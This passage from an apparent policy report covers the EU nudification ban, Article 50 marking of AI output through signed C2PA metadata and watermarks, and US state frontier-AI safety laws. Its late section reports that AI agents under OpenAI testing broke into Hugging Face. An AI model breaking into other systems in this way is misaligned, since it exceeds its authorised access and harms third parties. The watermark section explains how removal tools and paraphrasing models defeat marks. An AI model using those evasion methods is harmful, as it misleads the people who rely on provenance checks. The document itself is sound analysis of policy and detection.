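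The ban may not reach the source in most cases. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 MEPs. They found 50 MEPs, 46 of them women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. The 50 include people whose names appeared only in leftover search results. Eight MEPs, all women, had manipulated sexual images online at the time, and another 22 had pages showing their biography or portrait beside a link to a nudification tool. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover these "gateway" pages and the misuse of open models. They also note that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU.

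The fines are a smaller threat to such sites than to xAI. The maximum is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that the higher figure applies to most large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A nudification site with a turnover of €200,000 a year would therefore risk a fine of at most €14,000, and only if an authority could identify its owner. Blocking the ways people reach these tools may be more effective. On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep users from finding such tools.

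Enforcement is also uneven. In late November, 81 MEPs complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Belgium's digital minister had supported the ban in the Council, but the Belgian parliament had not set a date to vote on the bill appointing the authorities to enforce it. Victims there can take a provider to court themselves, but they would first have to find out which tool made the image.

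## Marking AI-generated content: rules that depend on unfinished technology

Since 2 December 2026, when the European nudification ban also took effect, chatbots, image generators and other generative systems that were on the EU market before 2 August have had to mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Systems launched since 2 August have had to do this from the start. When legislators agreed on this requirement in 2023, no single technique met all the conditions they attached to it, and none does now.

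Providers mainly use two techniques. They attach a signed record to the file, or they hide a pattern in the content itself.

### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content, such as the time a camera took a photograph. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata. The C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, adds a digital signature that exposes changes. A study for the European Commission by Fritz (2026), *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, explains the method, which works like this for an AI image:

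1. The generator calculates a hash of the image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture.
2. It writes a record containing the hash, the name of the model, the time and a statement that AI made the image.
3. It signs the record with a private key that only the provider holds, and stores both in the file.
4. A social network that receives the file recalculates the hash and checks the signature against a list of trusted signers.
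5. If everything matches, the network can tell users that the image is AI-generated.

The signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the record is true, because C2PA lets people sign false information just as easily. An image's origin is also easy to hide. A screenshot creates a new file with no record, and many websites delete metadata to save space. According to Fritz, C2PA data often takes up more than 10 kilobytes, sometimes more than the content it describes. Fritz also criticises the standard for its complexity and for accepting expired or revoked certificates.

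Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the C2PA coalition in February 2021, when the main worry was doctored photographs and misleading news images. They published the first version of the standard in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release. Policymakers who wanted to label AI images in 2023 therefore had a ready-made standard, though its designers had built it largely for a different problem.

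### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive a screenshot. Software typically watermarks an image by changing many pixels too slightly for a viewer to notice, and a detector looks for the pattern of those changes. Audio watermarks work similarly, with changes that listeners can't hear.

Text has no pixels to adjust, so the pattern has to be in the choice of words. In one method, which the United Nations University describes, a secret key divides the possible next words into favoured and unfavoured ones, and the model picks favoured words a little more often. Suppose the key favours half of the words at each step. Someone writing without the key will use favoured words about half the time by chance. If *g* of the *n* words in a text are favoured, the detector calculates

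z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would produce.

| Text | Favoured words | z | Chance of an unmarked text scoring this high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, straight from the model | 130 | 4.2 | About 1 in 75,000 |
| The same text after editing removes the pattern from half of it | 115 | 2.1 | About 1 in 50 |
| A 20-word extract from the original | 13 | 1.3 | About 1 in 8 |

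The detector's score supports a confident conclusion about the first text but not about the other two. If a university treated a score of 2.1 as proof of AI use, it would wrongly accuse about 2,000 of every 100,000 students who wrote their own essays.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, uses a different method, based on one that Google DeepMind published in 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) traces the underlying idea to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. When several words would do, such as "overcast" and "grey", a model normally picks one using a random number, but Claude uses a secret key and the preceding few words instead. Neither word becomes more common overall, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

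Both methods work only when more than one next word would be acceptable. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is correct, so the watermark can't affect the next word. Computer code and lightly proofread text also leave few choices, so they carry little of the pattern.

### From a White House promise to two laws

On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to develop "robust provenance, watermarking, or both" for AI-generated sound and images. The promise did not cover text and had no deadline or penalty.

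OpenAI worked on a watermark for text but scrapped it. According to Search Engine Journal, almost 30 per cent of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use the service less if its text were watermarked. Any company that was the only one to mark its text risked losing such users to a competitor.

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act reduces this disadvantage by requiring every provider in the EU market to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. Their methods must be effective, interoperable (able to work with other companies' systems), robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Systems that only help with standard editing are exempt. Jarovsky notes that providers who break the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

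Organisations that publish AI content have a separate duty to visibly label deepfakes. They must do the same for AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

California's AI Transparency Act, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024, covers generative systems with more than a million monthly users. It applies to images, video and sound but not text. Providers must put a hidden record of origin in the content, let users add a visible label, and offer a free detection tool. The legislature later moved the start date from January to August 2026, so that the Californian and European rules took effect in the same week, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* points out.

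| Date | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Providers of new generative systems in the EU | Mark their output |
| 2 August 2026 | Large providers in California | Mark images, video and sound, and offer a detector |
| 2 December 2026 | Providers of systems on the EU market before August | Mark their output |
| 1 January 2027 | Large online platforms in California | Keep origin data and show it to users |
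| 2 February 2027 | Signatories of the EU code of practice | Make their watermark detectors work together |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of new cameras and phones sold in California | Offer to record a picture's origin |

The European Commission proposed giving existing systems until February 2027, but the Parliament and the Council moved the deadline two months earlier, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). California's duty on platforms fills a gap in Article 50, which does not stop a social network from deleting a provider's metadata.

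### What the European code requires

The Act doesn't specify how to mark AI-generated content. The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which providers can sign voluntarily. Six independent experts wrote it after consulting more than 187 participants, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026, 53 days before the duty began. The Commission approved the content of its guidelines on the meaning of Article 50 later, on 20 July, but they become applicable only when translations into all EU languages are ready, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

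Signatories must normally use both signed metadata and a watermark. Text copied from a chat window can't carry metadata, so the code requires only a watermark, and only for text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, has said that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts and that the drafters discussed the threshold with major providers.

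The two layers cover some of each other's weaknesses. The watermark may remain after a screenshot removes the metadata, while intact metadata is more conclusive than a statistical test. But in another study for the Commission, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, Puccetti (2026) explains that a text watermark that survives editing also makes forgery easier. Someone could ask a chatbot for a harmless article, change a few words to make it libellous, and leave the watermark as apparent proof that the chatbot wrote it. Signed metadata would expose the change, but the forger can delete the metadata.

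According to the code, marks should, as far as feasible, survive compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, and printing and scanning. It sets no minimum success rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers test their own systems against internal ones, and national authorities can review the results. Authorities in different countries may disagree about what failure rate is acceptable.

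Providers must also offer a detector, usually free of charge. They may restrict a text detector to regulators, journalists, researchers and other verified experts, since its results can mislead. Fact-checkers currently have to try each company's detector in turn. Signatories must fix this by February 2027, for example by building a shared detector or adding a public signal to the content that shows which detector to use.

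### What is known of compliance

Bram Rijsbosch and colleagues at Maastricht University examined 50 widely used AI image generators before the European marking duty began, when marking was still voluntary. They found that only 38 per cent had adequate machine-readable marking.

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the code's section for providers, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). They include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, as well as Meta, which had refused to sign the earlier code on general-purpose models. Neither xAI nor the image company Midjourney had signed. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and may have to compare their own methods with the code's, according to the Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*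 (2026).

By signing the code, a company makes a promise but doesn't show that its marks work. Anthropic has published more detail in *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, which lists 19 models that support text watermarks. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes certain settings that control how the model picks words. The text detector is still in private preview, open to the groups named in the code and to some businesses. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to Europe, so the European rule also affects users in countries with no such law.

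Enforcement has barely started. Poland's AI office, which opened on 28 October, was the first national enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). The deadline for existing systems passed only days ago, so it is too early to know how many comply.

### How well the marks survive

Metadata often disappears without anyone trying to remove it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI video with C2PA data to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. In a larger test that month by the publication Indicator, several platforms labelled about 30 per cent of 516 AI-generated posts. Most of these platforms had promised to label such content, so the failure was partly a lack of will, and a better signature would not have helped.

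Image watermarks survive ordinary editing much better. In 2023 Meta researchers showed that their Stable Signature watermark could identify an image's origin more than 90 per cent of the time after they had cropped away nine-tenths of the image. They are more vulnerable to deliberate attacks. In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo presented UnMarker, a tool that disrupts the frequencies carrying the watermark without access to the key or the detector. After the attack, even the most resistant scheme they tested was detectable in only 43 per cent of images. The winners of a watermark-removal contest at the NeurIPS 2024 conference reported removing 95.7 per cent of the marks with almost no loss of image quality.

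In a 2023 University of Maryland study of text watermarks, researchers asked people to paraphrase watermarked passages thoroughly. The detector then needed 800 tokens on average to find the watermark with a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. That is four times the length at which the European code starts to require a watermark, although the study tested the favoured-word method and not Claude's. Software weakens watermarks more than human editors do. In 2025 Abdulrahman Diaa and colleagues used a few hours of computing time to train small, freely available language models to paraphrase text, and these models evaded every watermark the researchers tested.

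Most of these attacks were on published marking methods, and companies may keep stronger methods secret. The results still suggest that marks will identify content from people who don't mind them or don't think about them, but will seldom stop a determined forger.

### Whether labels change what people believe

A machine-readable mark has no effect on a viewer until an app or website displays it as a label. Experiments show that people notice visible labels and often believe them, but may still believe the content.

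Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford University (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a policy. They told some participants that AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95 per cent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much the message persuaded them.

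Video evidence seems hard to disregard too. In three experiments with 175 to 275 people each, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) showed participants a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. A specific warning that the video was fake reduced its influence, but many participants who believed the warning still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt.

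Labels can also lower trust in accurate content. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false. The effect was a third as large as the effect of labeling it false. This is a reasonable response to a label that describes how something was made, but since a true story can have an AI-written headline, an "AI-generated" label is a poor substitute for a fact-check.

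### Putting an unfinished technique into law

As early as 2024, the Center for Data Innovation's *The AI Act's AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep* argued that improving one of the Act's four required properties often weakens another. Puccetti's study for the Commission reached much the same conclusion about text in January 2026, seven months before the duty was due to take effect.

However, waiting for a better technique would probably have left most AI text unmarked. Aaronson proposed his method in 2022, and OpenAI decided against using a watermark for commercial reasons. Anthropic says it introduced its watermark to comply with the Act. Google had already put one in its Gemini chatbot, so the law was not the only reason for adoption. But the law put the same requirement on competitors, so companies had less reason to fear that marking would lose them users. The deadline also gives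 researchers many more marked texts and images to test than a voluntary scheme would have.

The deadline could entrench C2PA with its present faults. The code never names the standard, but IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news media, considers it the only technology that meets the code's requirements for metadata. That may be too strong, since Fritz describes a simpler alternative called SEAL, which also signs metadata and lets anyone find the public key through the internet's domain name system. But once cameras, editing programs and social networks all read C2PA, replacing it will be expensive even if SEAL proves better, which is another example of the Collingridge dilemma.

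People may also start to assume that unmarked content is genuine. Open-source systems are not exempt from Article 50, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), but someone running a downloaded model can often turn its marking off. Honest users may find marks on work that is largely their own. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised this concern about press releases that people write themselves and then ask Claude to tidy up or translate. Proofreading should leave too little of the watermark to detect, but a translation can carry a detectable one because Claude chooses every word. The Commission's final guidelines exempt translations from marking, but Claude marks them anyway.

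The legal texts leave room for better methods by putting the details in the documents that officials can change most easily. The Act requires four properties but no particular technique. Its explanatory recital lists watermarks, metadata and several other methods, and ends with "or other techniques" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Providers must also take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", much as they must under the nudification ban. The guidelines treat watermarking as one option among several, whereas the code makes it compulsory for signatories, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026). Even signatories may replace the two layers with a single new technique if they can prove it works at least as well. The AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, will review the code at least every two years (European Commission, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*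 web page). The 200-token threshold is also in the code, so changing it won't require a vote in the Parliament.

This flexibility makes the duty harder to enforce. A provider with a weak watermark can argue that nothing stronger was feasible, and without an agreed benchmark a regulator will struggle to prove otherwise. Researchers could build one now from a public collection of marked and unmarked content, a fixed set of edits and attacks to apply to it, and a maximum false-alarm rate. Whoever designs the benchmark will strongly influence how strict Article 50 is in practice.

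## From company safety frameworks to US state law

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make the largest AI developers publish a plan for preventing catastrophes and follow it. Developers began writing such plans voluntarily in 2023, two years before the first of these laws. Until then, accidents and scandals involving AI had barely figured in US federal policy.

Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, examined 63 AI strategy documents, about 2,300 pages, that the federal government published between 2016 and 2020. Fifty-seven of them discussed ethics, but only 10 mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest involving AI, even though the press had covered wrongful arrests, sexist hiring software and crashes of self-driving cars. Forty mentioned other kinds of events, such as military developments, technical advances or a computer's victory in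 a game. Schiff counted both groups as focusing events, but Birkland's definition would exclude most of the 40 because they harmed nobody. The study covers mainly the executive branch, so members of Congress may have talked about scandals more than these documents suggest.

### The surge of 2023

ChatGPT, rather than a disaster, brought AI to the attention of Congress. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most capable models. That autumn senators held nine closed forums on AI with executives, researchers and campaigners, but Congress passed no general law on AI safety.

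President Biden issued an executive order without Congress on 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. It required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and to share the results of their safety tests. An executive order needs no vote, so a president can issue one quickly and a successor can easily revoke it. President Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. State legislators kept the 10^26 threshold in all three state laws.

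### What a frontier safety framework contains

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published document on how it tests its most capable models and what it does if they prove dangerous. Most have the same basic structure, which an example about biological weapons can illustrate:

- **Capability threshold:** the model could give someone with a basic science degree substantial help in making a dangerous virus.
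- **Test:** volunteers plan the work with and without the model, and experts compare the results.
- **Safeguards:** once a model reaches the threshold, the developer filters requests about viruses and protects the model's files against theft.
- **Condition for stopping:** if those safeguards aren't ready, the developer holds back the release or stops training.

The developer thus decides what it will do before it knows the test results, when it has less money at stake.

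Anthropic published the first well-known safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Also in May 2024, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish frameworks, and about a dozen had done so by spring 2025. These promises were more specific than the White House commitments of July 2023, which covered both safety testing and the marking of AI content.

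In practice, a test may not show whether a model has reached a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with weapons. That was cautious, but the choice was Anthropic's, because a developer with a voluntary framework writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and can revise the document whenever it likes. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. As with watermarks, a developer that is stricter than its competitors may lose business unless a law binds them all.

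### SB 1047 and its veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024, when only Anthropic and OpenAI among the leading developers had published a framework. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill's text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, would have required developers to do much more than publish a framework. Before training a large model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing mass casualties or comparable harm. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and a new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have approved the rules.

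The penalties would have depended on how much the developer spent on computing power for the model. If a developer had spent $100 million and broken the law in a way that caused harm or imminent danger, the state could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one. The state could also have sued for damages.

The legislature passed the bill in August. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, reports that OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley opposed it. On 29 September, nine days after vetoing the browser bill AB 3048, Governor Newsom vetoed this bill too. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large system. He also wanted a law based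 on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. But he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

Newsom's objection to regulating models by size is reasonable, since training compute is only a rough guide to danger. But a bill that covered small models based on their risk would have applied to many more companies, including start-ups that had lobbied against SB 1047. His reasons therefore supported a broader law, although the bill's opponents mostly wanted a weaker one.

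### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to recommend a better approach. The group circulated a draft in March 2025, collected comments and published the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 17 June. Bommasani had already graded developers against the draft EU AI Act and helped to write its code of practice. The report took no position on any bill, but set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify", including more disclosure, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting incidents.

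The group was aware of its own timing, and part of its report discusses acting while policy windows are open. That part draws on the early internet, when design choices were hard to reverse later. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*, the group argues that such windows rarely stay open for long.

Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January. The month after the final report, he rewrote it to follow the recommendations (MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*). The Senate gave its final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025)), and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto.

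The report's influence is unusually easy to trace because the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), copies whole sentences from the report into its opening findings. One says policymakers can "align incentives to simultaneously protect consumers, leverage industry expertise", among other things. Bommasani and colleagues had named three key instruments for transparency: whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing. The matching sentence in the statute omits third-party evaluations.

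According to another finding, the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but not all of them reported consistently enough. Legislators thus took a solution companies had been using for two years and made it compulsory for all large developers. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its unreleased models and the risks of using its models internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those internal risks.

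SB 53 does not set a particular standard for these plans, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its bill analysis. A developer must define what it considers a dangerous capability, but the definition can be loose. It must also describe how it reviews risks before release, but need not name any result that would stop the release. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so companies can reduce their exposure to fines by promising less. Publication partly offsets this, because a developer that materially weakens its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and rivals, journalists and its own employees can read it.

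### What the four texts require

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework and audits in January 2028 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the main duties | All developers of those models | Those with revenue over $500 million | Those with revenue over $500 million | Those with revenue over $500 million |
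| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Deadline to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

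The three enacted laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

SB 53 did little to meet Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047. It still covers only models above 10^26 operations, and its revenue test limits the main duties to an even smaller group of companies. It's also harder to update, because the legislature has to pass any change to the compute threshold, which a state agency would have revised every year by regulation under SB 1047. The Department of Technology only makes annual recommendations, starting by January 2027. Wiener removed the ban on risky releases, the shutdown requirement, the audits, the new board and most of the financial risk, which were the parts of SB 1047 that could have stopped a product or cost a developer a great deal of money. The dates and the copied sentences suggest that the expert report gave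 Newsom a respectable reason to sign, but the lighter duties probably mattered at least as much.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after obtaining an agreement to amend it. In her memorandum, she objected to "broad compliance obligations" without enough specificity (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, brought most of the text into line with California's law. The original maximum penalties, $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, were ten times the final amounts (IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). The final Act leaves out the third-party audits and whistleblower protections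 of earlier drafts (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

New York kept a few provisions that California lacks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each of the ten subjects, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. The largest developers also pay for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so researchers with a better way to test or report on models can now take it there.

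The Illinois law moved fastest. SB 315 began in January 2025 as technical changes to the Predatory Loan Prevention Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. Sixteen months later, senators replaced the lending text with an AI law modelled on those of California and New York. The Senate passed it on 21 May 2026, and the full legislature had adopted it by 29 May (Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Using a bill already in the legislature saved months, as it did with the European ban on nudification, and having two statutes to copy from also saved time.

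Illinois also brought back the audit that California and New York had dropped. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars an auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and bars the developer from tying payment to the result. The auditor, who sees the unredacted documents, reports on any material departure from the law's requirements, including the requirement that the developer follow its framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

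Such an audit can reveal that a company skipped a test it promised to run, but not that the test was any good, because the auditor checks the company against the law and its own plan. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which accountants have had for decades. Equivalent standards for AI safety are at an early stage, and the people who develop them before 2028 will decide much of what the duty means.

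A law can also use published safety frameworks to limit developers' liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill from February, would have protected a developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. SB 315 instead lets the state enforce the commitments in a developer's framework.

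Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate the three states account for roughly 40 per cent of the US AI market. That share hardly matters for duties to publish, since a framework posted for Californians is available to everyone. Federal law is a bigger uncertainty. Hochul signed the RAISE Act despite a recent White House order that threatened to sue states over their AI laws and cut their broadband funding, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

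### Was the window too small?

In December 2024, between the veto and Trump's return to office, the researcher and policy specialist Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the policy window ChatGPT opened had been "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". Leicht thought safety advocates had asked for rules on dangers that hadn't yet appeared, so companies would feel the costs at once while nobody would notice the benefits for years. Warnings about AI-assisted pandemics had made some officials expect trouble sooner than it came, and the advocates lost credibility when early evidence suggested that the models of the time gave little help in causing one. The fight over SB 1047 had also created an organised opposition, which Leicht expected to do better next time.

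Despite the opposition, California passed SB 53 nine months later, and two more states followed with their own laws within a year. The failed bill contributed to SB 53, since its veto led directly to the expert report, which supplied language for the statute. Wiener and the groups behind both bills stayed with the proposal throughout, as Kingdon would have expected of policy entrepreneurs. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) calls their effort a "multi-year campaign".

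Leicht can still claim to have been largely right to doubt that advocates had improved their chances of passing comprehensive safety legislation by about 2028. The three state laws aren't comprehensive, and none of them lets a state stop a dangerous release. Opponents may have been quieter in 2025 because they had already won on the points they cared about most. So the policy window was large enough for a disclosure law that companies could comply with by extending what they already did, but not for SB 1047's restrictions.

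Leicht's alternative has fared worse in the United States. Leicht recommended putting effort into AI safety institutes, government bodies that had built up expertise while largely avoiding partisan conflict. The US AI Safety Institute was an exception, in Leicht's view, because the government had set it up alongside more contentious policy. Leicht warned that its power was at risk, along with Biden's executive order. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its priorities, which showed that a new administration could redirect such an institution about as easily as it could revoke an executive order. Newsom had cited the institute's forthcoming guidance in his veto message as an example of the evidence-based work that California should build on, and SB 1047 would have tied its audit rules to that guidance.

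The article suggested that advocates might do better to wait until the risks were more tangible. It added that this advice assumed fairly smooth progress, with warnings along the way.

### A focusing event in July 2026

One such warning came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". The event was sudden, rare and harmful, so it fits Birkland's definition.

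It can't explain the Illinois law, which the legislature had already passed. The clearest official response so far is California's lawsuit against OpenAI. The suit, filed on 16 November, alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. Critics of the pacing claim would expect this, since a state can sue over a new technology without waiting for a new statute.

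Newsom has also signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessments of AI risks. The expert report had recommended this, but SB 53 left it out. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, mentions news from the same week about the dangers of AI agents. But McNerney had introduced the bill in February 2025, so at most the break-in may have helped it pass.

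The event also exposed a gap in the new state laws. All three define a "critical safety incident" in four ways, and three of these require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. If an AI system breaks into another company's computers and injures nobody, the developer has to report it only if it meets the fourth definition. This definition covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit, which gives a developer another argument for not reporting. Legislators could close the gap by adding serious unauthorised access to other people's systems as a fifth definition.

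### Slowing the technology

States have tried to pass laws faster, but some people who work on AI would rather slow the technology down. In the formula for growth while a law is in progress, 2^(*T/d*), this means raising the doubling time *d* instead of cutting the legislative time *T*. If METR's time horizon doubled every 196.5 days instead of every 131, it would grow 13-fold during a two-year legislative process instead of 48-fold. With a 131-day doubling time, legislators would have to finish in 16 months to limit growth to 13-fold.

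On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Governments lack the means to slow down because nobody can yet reliably verify from outside what a foreign laboratory is training.

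Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause. In November he set out a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Under the plan, developers of the most capable models would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company, and the government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next.

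The first two duties extend what the state laws already require companies to describe. The power to block training goes further than SB 1047 did, and the waiting period is new. If a much stronger model arrived once a year, a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen each cycle by at most 16 to 25 per cent. The effect would be smaller in practice, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

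Anthropic has tried a version of this on itself. Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

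That is about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. Such forecasts depend heavily on their assumptions, but a small number is plausible, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and its competitors have made no matching commitment. Six weeks might still be enough to fix a particular security flaw. But a delay by one company gives legislatures almost no extra time to catch up, which supports Amodei's case for a rule that binds all the leading developers. It also supports the letter's emphasis on an international effort, because a rule binding only American companies would let foreign rivals catch up.

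David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that leading companies want rules they can afford and newcomers can't. It deserves some weight, given Stigler's argument about whom regulation tends to benefit. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who all run established developers, had backed Amodei's September call. Leicht had already observed in 2024 that critics made this charge whenever demands for safety testing matched what the leading developers wanted.

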